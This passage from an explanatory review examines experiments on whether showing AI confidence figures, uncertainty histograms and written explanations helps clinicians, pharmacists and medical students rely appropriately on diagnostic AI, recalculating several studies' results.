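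A clinician's opinion can also influence a language model's answer. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI either produced its diagnoses independently or saw the clinician's first. Among the 29 cases of each kind that the researchers examined, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of the independent cases and 48% of the others. Agreement from an AI that has already seen the clinician's diagnoses is weak confirmation, and it is dangerous for anyone who stops looking once the AI agrees. Developers should therefore have the model answer before it receives the clinician's diagnoses, even if the screen shows its answer only afterwards.

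Showing the output only on request keeps the screen clear, but it relies on doctors knowing when they need help, and a doctor who is wrong but certain won't ask. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* examined 959 patients whose radiologists could choose whether to use fracture-detection software. The radiologists missed 57 fractures that the software found, but they found 37 that it missed and raised fewer false alarms than the software. Some of the 57 might have been caught if the output had appeared automatically, although a radiologist can also see a correct mark and reject it.

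The invented tool should probably have the doctor record her reading with one click, then show its result automatically. It can show the heat map and test data when she asks for them. A scope warning should always be visible, since a doctor won't look for a limit she doesn't know about.

### One X-ray, two displays

A 70-year-old man with lung fibrosis comes to the emergency department with a cough and a fever. The invented tool gives him a 60% probability of pneumonia. In a bad display, this message covers part of the X-ray as soon as the doctor opens it:

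An example display shows "**PNEUMONIA: HIGH RISK**" in red, followed by "AI confidence: 60%. Model AUC: 0.94." and "Results may be less accurate in some populations. For decision support only."

Every line could be true, but the doctor sees the answer before she has looked at the X-ray, and "high risk" may lead her to treat without considering the 60%. She might also misread the 60% as the tool's confidence that the risk is high. The AUC doesn't help her with this patient, and she can't tell from "some populations" that he belongs to one of them.

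In a good display, the doctor first sees the X-ray alone and clicks "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" or "unsure". The following text then appears beside the image:

> **Pneumonia: 60%.** At this hospital, 118 of the last 200 patients with a figure near 60% had pneumonia.
> **This patient has lung fibrosis.** Only 3 of those 200 patients did, so the figure may be wrong for him.
> The tool has read the X-ray only. It has not seen his symptoms or blood tests.
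> Show heat map | Show test results | Report an error

She can see from the frequency what the 60% means and where it comes from. The warning includes the patient's condition and the count, so she can see why she shouldn't rely on the figure. She learns from the third line that his fever is additional evidence. She might ask a radiologist, or compare the X-ray with an older one to see whether the patch is new or an old scar. A more cautious hospital would withhold the figure for patients with fibrosis until it had tested the system on more of them.

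This display is still a proposal. Before using it, the developers could show each version to a different group of emergency doctors and ask them how likely pneumonia is, whether the figure is as reliable for this man as for other patients, and what they would do next. If doctors who see the second version still answer "60%, as reliable as usual", the warning has failed and the developers need to rewrite it.

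## Experiments on whether showing confidence improves reliance

A doctor may understand what the hypothetical pneumonia tool's 60% means and still follow the tool when it is wrong. Few researchers have tested whether showing such a figure improves clinicians' decisions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of health professionals using AI, from a search that ended in May 2025. Only two tested the effect of showing how certain the AI was. In one, the information improved diagnoses, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain. The review left out studies with fewer than 30 participants.

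### What a fair test needs

Both groups have to see the same cases and advice, with the confidence figure as the only difference. If one group also gets a heat map or a list of alternatives, nobody can tell which addition changed the decisions.

Researchers also have to score right and wrong advice separately, because a confidence display can raise the total number of correct decisions while making over-reliance worse. Suppose a tool is right on 80 of 100 X-rays, and a doctor follows 80% of its outputs whether they are right or wrong. She makes 68 correct decisions, 64 by following right outputs and 4 by rejecting wrong ones. Seeing a confidence figure then leads her to follow 90% of outputs, again whether they are right or wrong. Her total rises to 74, but she is no better at spotting errors and now follows 18 of the 20 wrong outputs instead of 16. If the tool were right on only 40 X-rays,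 the same change would lower her total from 44 to 42.

The overall effect still matters, because a display that helps doctors reject wrong advice may also make them reject correct advice, which is usually much more common.

Trust ratings can't replace either measure. A doctor's trust should rise when the tool is right and fall when it is wrong, so a higher average rating could be good or bad. Jackson and colleagues recommend measuring clinicians' attitudes, their actions and the accuracy of their decisions together. Only five of the 45 studies did so, and 13 distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice.

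These experiments assume that the researchers know which advice was right. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a classifier. AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, as measured against labels from the public collection that also supplied the classifier's training data. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded 23 of the images as too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. A classifier learns the errors in its labels, and if the same labels are used for scoring, a student who copies one of those errors is marked correct. The panel was also an imperfect standard, since its members often disagreed before they discussed the images.

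### Thirty pharmacists and a histogram

The clearest comparison comes from pharmacy. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), Lester, Rowell and colleagues had 30 US pharmacists do an everyday task, checking that the pills in a vial match the prescription. On a website, each pharmacist compared a photograph of the filled vial with a reference photograph and accepted or rejected the fill. They did this 100 times with help from a neural network and 100 times without it, in random order.

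The researchers randomly assigned 30 pharmacists to two groups of 15. One group received plain advice, which showed whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and scoring matched. The other group saw the same marks plus a histogram of the network's predicted probabilities. The network produced 50 predictions for each photograph by Monte Carlo dropout, and a wide spread indicated uncertainty. Both groups saw the same photographs and the same advice. The researchers knew which pills were in each vial, so the correct answers were certain.

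This table shows how often the pharmacists made the correct decision. The last column gives their accuracy without AI on all right fills and all misfills.

| Fill and AI advice | Trials per 100 | Plain advice | With histogram | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right fill, AI says accept | 60 | 99.2% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Misfill, AI says reject | 22 | 91.8% | 96.1% | 81.2% |
| Misfill, AI says accept | 2 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 81.2% |
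| Right fill, AI says reject | 16 | 81.2% | 86.2% | 94.6% |
| All trials | 100 | 94.2% | 93.1% | 91.3% |

The histogram group did better in three of the four situations but slightly worse overall. The totals follow from the mix of trials:

with histogram: 0.60 × 94.1 + 0.22 × 96.1 + 0.02 × 83.3 + 0.16 × 86.2 = 93.1%

plain advice: 0.60 × 99.2 + 0.22 × 91.8 + 0.02 × 76.7 + 0.16 × 81.2 = 94.2%

The histogram group lost 3.1 points in the first situation, which made up most of the trials, and gained 1.9 points across the other three. The overall gap is about 18 decisions out of 1,500 in each group, which is small enough to be due to chance.

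The same figures show that displaying uncertainty reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. The advice was right in 82 trials and wrong in 18. Pharmacists with plain advice followed 19% of the wrong advice, compared with 14% for those with the histogram. But the histogram group rejected 5.4% of the right advice, compared with 2.8% in the plain group.

Lester and colleagues think that the histogram introduced doubt and made pharmacists more inclined to reject a fill, whatever the AI advised. That fits the trials in which the advice was "accept", but not those in which it was "reject". When the AI wrongly advised "reject", the histogram group rejected 14% of the correct fills and the plain group 19%. The histogram group also followed correct "reject" advice more often than the plain group did. Both differences are what a confidence display is supposed to achieve.

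### How the mix of cases changes the verdict

Nearly a quarter of the fills in the trial were wrong, whereas Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5% in real pharmacies. Their network normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly. The next table applies the pharmacists' accuracy in each situation to other mixes of situations, listed in the same order as the rows above.

| Mix per 100 fills | Plain advice | With histogram |
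|---|---|---|
| Equal: 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 87.2% | 89.9% |
| The trial: 60 / 22 / 2 / 16 | 94.2% | 93.1% |
| Rough guess at a real pharmacy: 97 / 1.5 / 0 / 1.5 | 98.8% | 94.0% |

The histogram performs clearly better with the first mix and clearly worse with the last, although the pharmacists behave identically with each mix. An overall accuracy figure from a reliance experiment therefore means little unless its weighting matches the mix of cases clinicians see.

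Accuracy also treats both errors as equally bad, although accepting a wrong fill may poison a patient and rejecting a correct one leads only to a second check. In the trial's mix, the histogram led to about two extra checks of correct fills for every additional misfill it stopped. In the rough pharmacy mix, it would lead to about 75. A US community pharmacy dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so its staff would recheck roughly 59 more correct fills a week to stop less than one more misfill. Lester and colleagues argue that needless checks are better than wrong medicines, which is easy to accept at two checks per misfill but much less obvious at 75.

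These calculations assume that pharmacists would behave the same way with a different proportion of misfills, but they probably wouldn't. A pharmacist who sees a misfill every few days may look less carefully than one who sees misfills in a quarter of the photographs, and she may stop checking if the AI is almost always right.

### Two decisions out of thirty

The most alarming error is approving a misfill because the AI approved it. Lester and colleagues say that the histogram acted as a safeguard in these cases, with 83.3% of decisions correct compared with 76.7% for plain advice. But only two of the 100 trials were of this kind, and both groups judged the same two photographs. Each group of 15 pharmacists therefore made 30 such decisions, of which about 25 were correct with the histogram and 23 with plain advice. A difference of two decisions is no basis for a claim about safety.

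If the true rates were 83.3% and 76.7%, a trial would need about 560 such decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even this number assumes that all decisions are independent, and decisions by the same pharmacist are not. The drop from 99.2% to 94.1% on right fills is more reliable because it is based on 900 decisions per group. But only 15 pharmacists made those 900 decisions, and one very cautious pharmacist who rejected most of her 60 right fills could account for nearly all of the drop.

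The groups also differed in average age, which was about 36 years in the histogram group and 43 in the other. The comparison with no AI is weaker still, because the researchers used different photographs for it.

Pharmacists who saw the histogram reported more trust in the AI, even though they rejected more of its correct "accept" advice. They also decided faster in all four situations, by an average of 0.3 to 1.9 seconds. Measuring only trust and speed would have made the histogram look successful and missed the fall in accuracy on correct fills.

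### What happens to confidence when researchers add errors

A network that is right 98% of the time makes too few mistakes for a short experiment, so Lester and colleagues chose photographs on which it was right only 79% of the time. The advice was right slightly more often, in 82 trials, because the network sometimes misidentified a pill but still correctly reported a mismatch. Many studies of reliance select cases in a similar way, which can miscalibrate the confidence figure they are meant to test.

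Suppose a tool is calibrated and 98.46% accurate. Of its outputs at 95% confidence, 19 are right for each one that is wrong. If the experimenters pick right and wrong outputs at random until only 79% are right, the odds become:

new odds = 19 × (0.79 ÷ 0.21) ÷ (0.9846 ÷ 0.0154) = 1.1

Outputs still labelled 95% confident are now right only 53% of the time. Participants who trust them would look over-reliant, although the figure would have been reliable in normal use. The pharmacists' histogram was not a simple percentage, so the size of the effect in that trial is unknown. Researchers can avoid the problem by recalculating the confidence figures for the selected cases, or by keeping the natural mix of cases and running a much longer trial.

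### What the studies with doctors measured

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, on breast ultrasound images. The clinicians first diagnosed ten images alone as healthy, benign or malignant. They then diagnosed four more sets of ten with help from an AI that was 81% accurate. The first set came with only the AI's diagnosis, the second added a probability for each diagnosis, and the last two also marked the tumour's location.

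The paper's results do not support its summary's claims that high confidence scores substantially increased trust and that they led to over-reliance, which reduced accuracy. Confidence scores of 90% or more raised trust by 0.10 points on the rating scale compared with advice shown without a score, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.169).

The paper's claim about accuracy seems to rest on two swapped p-values. It reports a drop of 1.5 points for high confidence (p = 0.020) and a drop of 8.7 points for low confidence (p = 0.675). Both p-values can be right only if the second estimate is about 30 times less precise than the first, but in the paper's analysis of trust, the two estimates are about equally precise. Swapping the p-values for accuracy makes those estimates about equally precise too, with standard errors of 3.6 and 3.7 points. Most likely, then, clinicians did worse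 on images where the AI had low confidence, and high confidence made no detectable difference. The drop at low confidence needs no psychological explanation, since an AI tends to be unsure about images that are hard for everyone.

The evidence that low AI confidence affects clinicians' behaviour is more convincing. Clinicians trusted and agreed with the AI less when its confidence was below 90%, and they took longer to decide. The researchers did not score responses to right and wrong advice separately, so it is unknown whether this caution was appropriate. The cases with confidence figures also used different images from the cases without them, came later in the session and sometimes had extra markings, so the study fails the first condition of a fair test as well.

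Duan and colleagues tested the spinal tuberculosis software described earlier, which outlines infected tissue on MRI scans, with nine physicians. Each physician saw 30 outlined scans, half with a coloured map of the software's uncertainty and half without. With the map, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The physicians also rated the outlines as better with the map, although it did not change them.

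These results are odd because the map was meant as a warning. The researchers deliberately included ten poor outlines, and an effective map should have lowered physicians' trust in those and led them to spend longer on them, but the averages can't show whether it did. The map highlighted the faulty area in four of five obvious failures, but the researchers did not measure whether physicians corrected the outlines. Trust rose most among the trainees, who may be the least able to notice when their trust is misplaced.

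In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts who planned nurses' shifts with the help of a forecast reported less confidence in their own decisions when they saw the forecast's uncertainty. Their confidence had no significant relationship with their performance, so the drop doesn't indicate whether they performed better or worse.

Experts can still agree with an AI's errors when they see an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged an AI's classification of blood cells alongside its uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. The study had no comparison group, so it is unknown whether they would have agreed more often without the score.

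### How much better could doctors do?

Confidence displays can help only if doctors currently rely on AI badly, and larger studies suggest that many do. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, report simulations with over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI, heart tracings and endoscopy. The professionals made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which raised average accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Ignoring good advice was more common and more serious than following bad advice, and appropriate reliance was well below 50%.

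That last figure sounds worse than it may be. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, an experiment by a team that includes Cabitza and Campagner, give a formula for appropriate reliance that adds up four shares of cases:

- the AI was wrong and the person's final answer was right;
- the AI was right and corrected the person's wrong first answer;
- the AI and both of the person's answers were right, and the person became surer;
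- the AI and both of the person's answers were wrong, and the person became less sure.

Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right in 80 of 100 cases, independently of each other. Both are right in 64 cases, only the doctor in 16, only the AI in 16 and neither in 4. If the doctor always kept her right answers and accepted the AI's corrections, she would be 96% accurate, but she would score only 32% for appropriate reliance if her certainty never changed. If Cabitza and colleagues calculated their score this way, a score below 50% doesn't mean that doctors relied on the AI badly in most cases. The small gain in accuracy is easier to interpret.

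*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) shows that dermatologists lost most of the possible gain from an AI's advice by keeping their own wrong answers. In the study, 223 dermatologists each classified 24 sets of images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, before and after seeing the advice. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of them. In another 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist abandoned the right answer in 82. The net gain was 57 correct answers in 5,352, or about one percentage point. If the dermatologists had followed all the correct advice and rejected all the wrong advice, they would have gained 26 points.

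The doctors in this study mainly erred by relying on the AI too little, which suggests that a confidence display would have to increase their reliance. The study did not test such a display, but one that only made the doctors more sceptical, as the histogram seemed to make pharmacists when fills were correct, could reduce a gain that is already tiny.

### When people and AI fail on the same cases

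Showing a confidence score can change how much people trust each AI output without improving their decisions. The standard example is a 2020 experiment in which Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had people predict incomes with an AI's help. As Poelitz and colleagues summarise it, participants who saw confidence scores accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, as they should. Their decisions did not improve, because the cases where the AI had low confidence were also hard for the participants, who had no better answer to give when they rejected the AI's.

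To see when this happens, suppose the invented pneumonia tool reads 100 X-rays. It has high confidence in 80 and gets 76 of them right, and it has low confidence in 20 and gets 10 right. Two doctors both use the confidence figure sensibly, following the tool when its confidence is high and their own judgement when it is low.

| Correct diagnoses (invented tool) | 80 high-confidence X-rays | 20 low-confidence X-rays | Total |
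|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Dr A alone | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Dr A using the confidence figure | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Dr B alone | 68 | 16 | 84 |
| Dr B using the confidence figure | 76 | 16 | 92 |

Dr A would do just as well by following the tool every time, because she finds the same 20 X-rays hard. Dr B gains six correct diagnoses. Her skill on the easy X-rays is actually lower than Dr A's, but she is good at the ones that confuse the tool. For a doctor who uses the figure this way:

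gain over always following = share of low-confidence cases × (doctor's accuracy on them − tool's accuracy on them)

For Dr B, the gain is 0.2 × (80% − 50%) = 6 points. As with withholding an answer, showing confidence helps only if the doctor is more accurate than the tool on the low-confidence cases. The confidence figure also has to be informative. If the tool gave low confidence to 20 X-rays at random, it would be right on 86% of them and Dr B on 84%, so she would lose 0.4 points by trusting herself.

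Unlike people predicting incomes, a doctor who sees low confidence can order a CT scan or call a radiologist. If a CT gave the right diagnosis for 18 of the 20 doubtful patients, Dr A would reach 94 correct diagnoses, more than Dr B reached by judgement alone. An experiment in which participants can only keep or change their answer may underestimate the value of a confidence figure. It could also leave out the downside that all 20 patients need a scan.

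Participants may also fail to act on the stated confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people had observed influenced them more than the AI's stated confidence. If doctors behave the same way, they will give little weight to a stated confidence of 95% from a tool they have recently seen make mistakes, even if the tool is well calibrated.

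### Good and bad classifiers

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, varied the AI's accuracy. They asked 135 people recruited online to name the object in 192 blurred or distorted photographs. Each person answered alone, then saw advice from one of three classifiers and could change the answer. One classifier was less accurate than the average person, one was about as accurate and one was more accurate. About half of the participants saw the AI's confidence as shades of green, and the rest saw only its first choice.

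Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. It made no significant difference with the middle one. If 80% of answers were correct without the display, about 82% would be correct with it when using the best classifier, and about 75% when using the worst.

The confidence display made people less likely to change their answer with the best classifier and more likely to change it with the other two. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people with the best classifier used the shades to decide when to keep an answer they were sure of, whereas people with the worst classifier were misled by them. The worst classifier had both the lowest accuracy and the largest calibration error, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the harm.

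People who saw confidence also saw every object the AI considered possible, while the others saw a single suggestion. Some of the extra switching may therefore have come from the longer list rather than the confidence shades.

### Confidence that points the wrong way

Fregosi and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of misleading confidence. They gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could revise their answer. The "AI" giving the advice was a script that got ten puzzles right. On eight puzzles the label matched the accuracy of the advice, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven the label was misleading, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. On the other five it was "medium".

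The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels matched, but by only 2 points when they were reversed. Reversed labels also made both kinds of reliance error more common. The researchers measured each error as a ratio of harmful to helpful responses. The ratio for abandoning a right answer because of wrong advice rose from 0.14 with matching labels to 0.46 with reversed ones, and the ratio for keeping a wrong answer despite right advice rose from 0.54 to 6.29. By this measure, showing low confidence in right advice did more harm than showing high confidence in wrong advice, which matters for doctors who already tend to ignore good advice.

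Participants hardly noticed when the confidence labels were reversed. On a four-point scale, they rated advice with matching labels as only slightly more useful than advice with reversed labels (2.21 and 2.09). The gap between high-confidence and low-confidence advice was much larger (2.48 and 1.87). A hospital may therefore miss bad calibration if it relies on doctors' satisfaction to detect it.

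The matching labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated", have a stronger property than calibration because they effectively told participants which advice was right. A calibrated tool is wrong on one in five of its outputs at 80% confidence, and this experiment would count each of those errors as "miscalibrated". The gain of 20 points is therefore close to the most that such labels could achieve with these people and puzzles, and a real tool with perfect calibration would achieve less. The AI was also right only half of the time, and everyone saw the puzzles in the same order. The two kinds of label came with different puzzles, so some of the gap between 20 and 2 points may reflect how hard the puzzles were.

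Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in 2022 that people are sometimes more accurate when an AI appears more confident than it should, according to Fregosi and colleagues. This is an argument for overstating confidence on purpose, and the effect is plausible if people ignore too much good advice, as the dermatologists did. But the exaggeration would also apply to wrong advice, and doctors can't use an inflated figure to judge whether the probability of pneumonia exceeds the threshold for treatment. The amount of exaggeration would also have to vary by doctor, because the amount that helps a stubborn doctor would mislead one who already trusts the AI.

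### Trials of prediction sets

The pharmacists saw a histogram, the breast specialists saw percentages and the physicians who reviewed spinal scans saw a coloured map. A prediction set such as "pneumonia or heart failure" may affect decisions differently, because it gives the doctor a second diagnosis to consider and also signals uncertainty. An experiment that compared prediction sets with single diagnoses would have the same weakness as the experiment with the shades of green. A better comparison group would see the tool's two most likely diagnoses for every patient, regardless of its confidence level. If doctors with prediction sets still did better, the reason would be that the length of their list varied with the tool's uncertainty.

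Researchers would also need a new definition of right advice, the simplest being a set that contains the true diagnosis. They could then count how often doctors choose a diagnosis outside a set that contains the true one, and how often they stay inside a set that omits it. The second error is the dangerous one, and measuring it takes a large trial because sets with a 90% target omit the true diagnosis for only about one patient in ten. A trial that needed 560 such cases in each group would need about 5,600 readings in each.

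## What happens when an explanation is shown beside the confidence figure

Developers rarely show a confidence figure by itself. The hypothetical pneumonia tool shows the figure beside a heat map and a line of written reasons, so that a doctor can check the reasons and reject the output if the reasons are bad. But plausible reasons may make her more willing to follow the tool when it is wrong.

Overall accuracy can't distinguish an explanation that helps doctors catch the tool's errors from one that merely leads them to follow the tool more often. As with confidence displays, following an accurate tool more often will raise the number of correct decisions even if doctors catch no more of its errors.

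Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance with AI. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. These totals don't distinguish explanations that exposed errors from those that only persuaded clinicians. In three of the studies they reviewed, explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong.

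*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports one of the clearer gains. The accuracy of 76 dermatologists, averaged over patients with and without melanoma, was 79.9% with the AI's plain output and 82.7% with explanations added. But only 34 improved, while 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

### Medical students and ChatGPT's reasons

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and probabilities together in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. They had 257 Chinese medical students work through 15 prescription cases with five options each, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Students divided 100% among the options, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o and could then revise their figures. The researchers randomly assigned students to see either a single recommendation or probabilities for the options, with or without a written explanation.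 Accuracy here means the average probability that students gave to the correct option.

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right (from 87.4% to 93.7%) and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong (from 14.3% to 9.4%). These figures come from the version dated 9 December 2025, and an earlier draft gives different ones. The results for each display show what the explanation did to the probabilities:

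| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Probabilities only | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Probabilities and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

When no explanation was shown, students who saw probabilities resisted wrong advice better than those who saw a recommendation (18.2% versus 10.4%). Adding an explanation removed most of that advantage.

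Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities more than double the harm from explanations, because adding an explanation lowered accuracy on wrong advice by 6.6 points when probabilities were shown and by 3.1 points when they were not. But that 3.5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so it could easily be chance. Students who saw probabilities and an explanation also did better on wrong advice than students who saw a recommendation and an explanation, who did worst of the four groups.

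The probabilities may also have been less useful than a good confidence figure. In the paper's mathematical model, the AI always gives its recommended option a probability of 73%, its overall accuracy. A constant figure reminds students that the AI can be wrong but doesn't show them which cases are doubtful.

To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how accurate each student must have thought the AI was. Suppose a student gives an option 30% before the AI recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other four options, Bayes' rule gives:

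new probability = (0.30 × 0.73) ÷ (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27 ÷ 4) = 82%

A student who raises the option to 90% instead is treating the AI as 84% accurate. That was the average when the advice was right and came without an explanation. Explanations raised the average to 88% for right advice and from 76% to 79% for wrong advice. Most of the students' excess trust was therefore present without explanations. Explanations made students rely on the AI slightly more whether its advice was right or wrong, and the gap between the two hardly changed.

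The explanation moved students towards the AI's advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. When students' own first choice was right and the AI's advice was wrong, their accuracy was 36% without an explanation and 21% with one. Among students whose first choice was wrong, an explanation raised accuracy from 75% to 88% when the AI was right.

Even so, students with explanations never beat the AI. Someone who relied entirely on its recommendation would have scored 73%, slightly more than the best group. The results on wrong advice come from only four of the 15 cases, and the participants were students answering exam-style questions.

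Even correct explanations may not help novices. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students and found that misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

### Skin photographs

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. The comparison group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence figure. The other groups saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a rationale written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

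In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. The table shows how much accuracy changed from people's unaided answers.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
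| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The four displays rank in the same order in every column, except that the order reverses when the AI was wrong. Displays that helped more with correct advice therefore did more harm with wrong advice, as one would expect if the explanations mainly persuaded people. The differences between displays in the last column were not significant, but written rationales did significantly more harm than the plain prediction (p = 0.035).

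A hospital can use figures like these to work out how accurate an AI must be before a persuasive explanation pays off:

AI accuracy needed = loss when wrong ÷ (gain when right + loss when wrong)

Compared with the plain prediction, the rationale raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong, so it improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than 58% of the time. For the medical students, the threshold was 44%. Almost any tool worth buying would exceed both thresholds, but this calculation lets one newly avoided false alarm offset one newly missed melanoma.

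Part of the harm may come from how the researchers produced the rationales. They gave GPT-4V a separate image classifier's prediction and asked it for an explanation, using a prompt that they say may have encouraged a confident tone. The rationales could not describe how the classifier had reached its answer. In one case, the classifier classified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the rationale read, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A layperson can check this on the photograph and still be misled, because harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

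The second experiment gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Without AI help, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. AI help raised that by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice had almost no effect, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects doctors from persuasive errors.

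The evidence for that is weak because the doctors' accuracy was already low, which left few right answers for the AI to overturn. The AI was wrong on about 2.5 of each doctor's 12 cases. If doctors were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, the 153 doctors together would have had about 44 right answers for the AI to overturn, or 11 per display, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

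The measure of deference has a similar flaw. The study classed participants as "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. But a doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing both of two cases where the AI was wrong, and so would look deferential. This may be part of why "deferential" doctors had also done worse unaided. The study's one better argument for expertise is that 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did on the same task.

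Zewe (2026) reports in the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The gain was largest there, at 25.8 points compared with 17.7 for the written rationale, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). Xu warns in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. But their final accuracy didn't depend on the order.

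One result favours the rationales. Among doctors who saw them, the correlation between confidence in their own answers and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This might matter more in practice than a few points of accuracy, because a doctor who knows which of her answers may be wrong can order a test or refer the patient.

### Radiologists and three kinds of advice

Radiologists seem to have gained more from written reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning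 that led to one diagnosis.

With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists were right 12.2 points more often than without AI and 7.2 points more often than with the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think that the reasoning helped them judge when to override the AI. The shares of advice that radiologists followed give little support for this:

| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
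|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases in which the accompanying text was right and cases in which it was wrong.)

Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the plain diagnosis. With the reasoning, they followed right advice more often and also got more of it, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right. But the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists were right on 94% of those cases with the reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the plain diagnosis.

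The result for the list is more worrying, because radiologists usually followed its first choice when it was wrong, even though it also named alternatives, which ought to encourage doubt. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so readers stop thinking of others. If they are right, a prediction set could have the same effect. But the errors were in a different selection of cases for each format (seven for the list and five for the plain diagnosis), so the list's errors may have been harder to spot.

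### Reasons that a reader can check

Explanations can help people catch errors in some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of support on both visual puzzles and verbal logic questions from the US law school entrance test.

In the first of two experiments with visual puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised the accuracy of 27 people from 37% to 50%. Then seeing an explanation left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 49%, but made them surer of their answers. In the second experiment, with 100 people, neither explanations nor probabilities significantly improved on the AI's answer alone. People who saw a written rationale corrected 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 38% for those who saw probabilities. That difference could be due to chance, and the two groups saw answers from different AI models.

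The logic questions gave the opposite result. Here 80 people had help from an AI that was right on 60% of the questions:

| Support on logic questions | Right answers followed | AI errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With written rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

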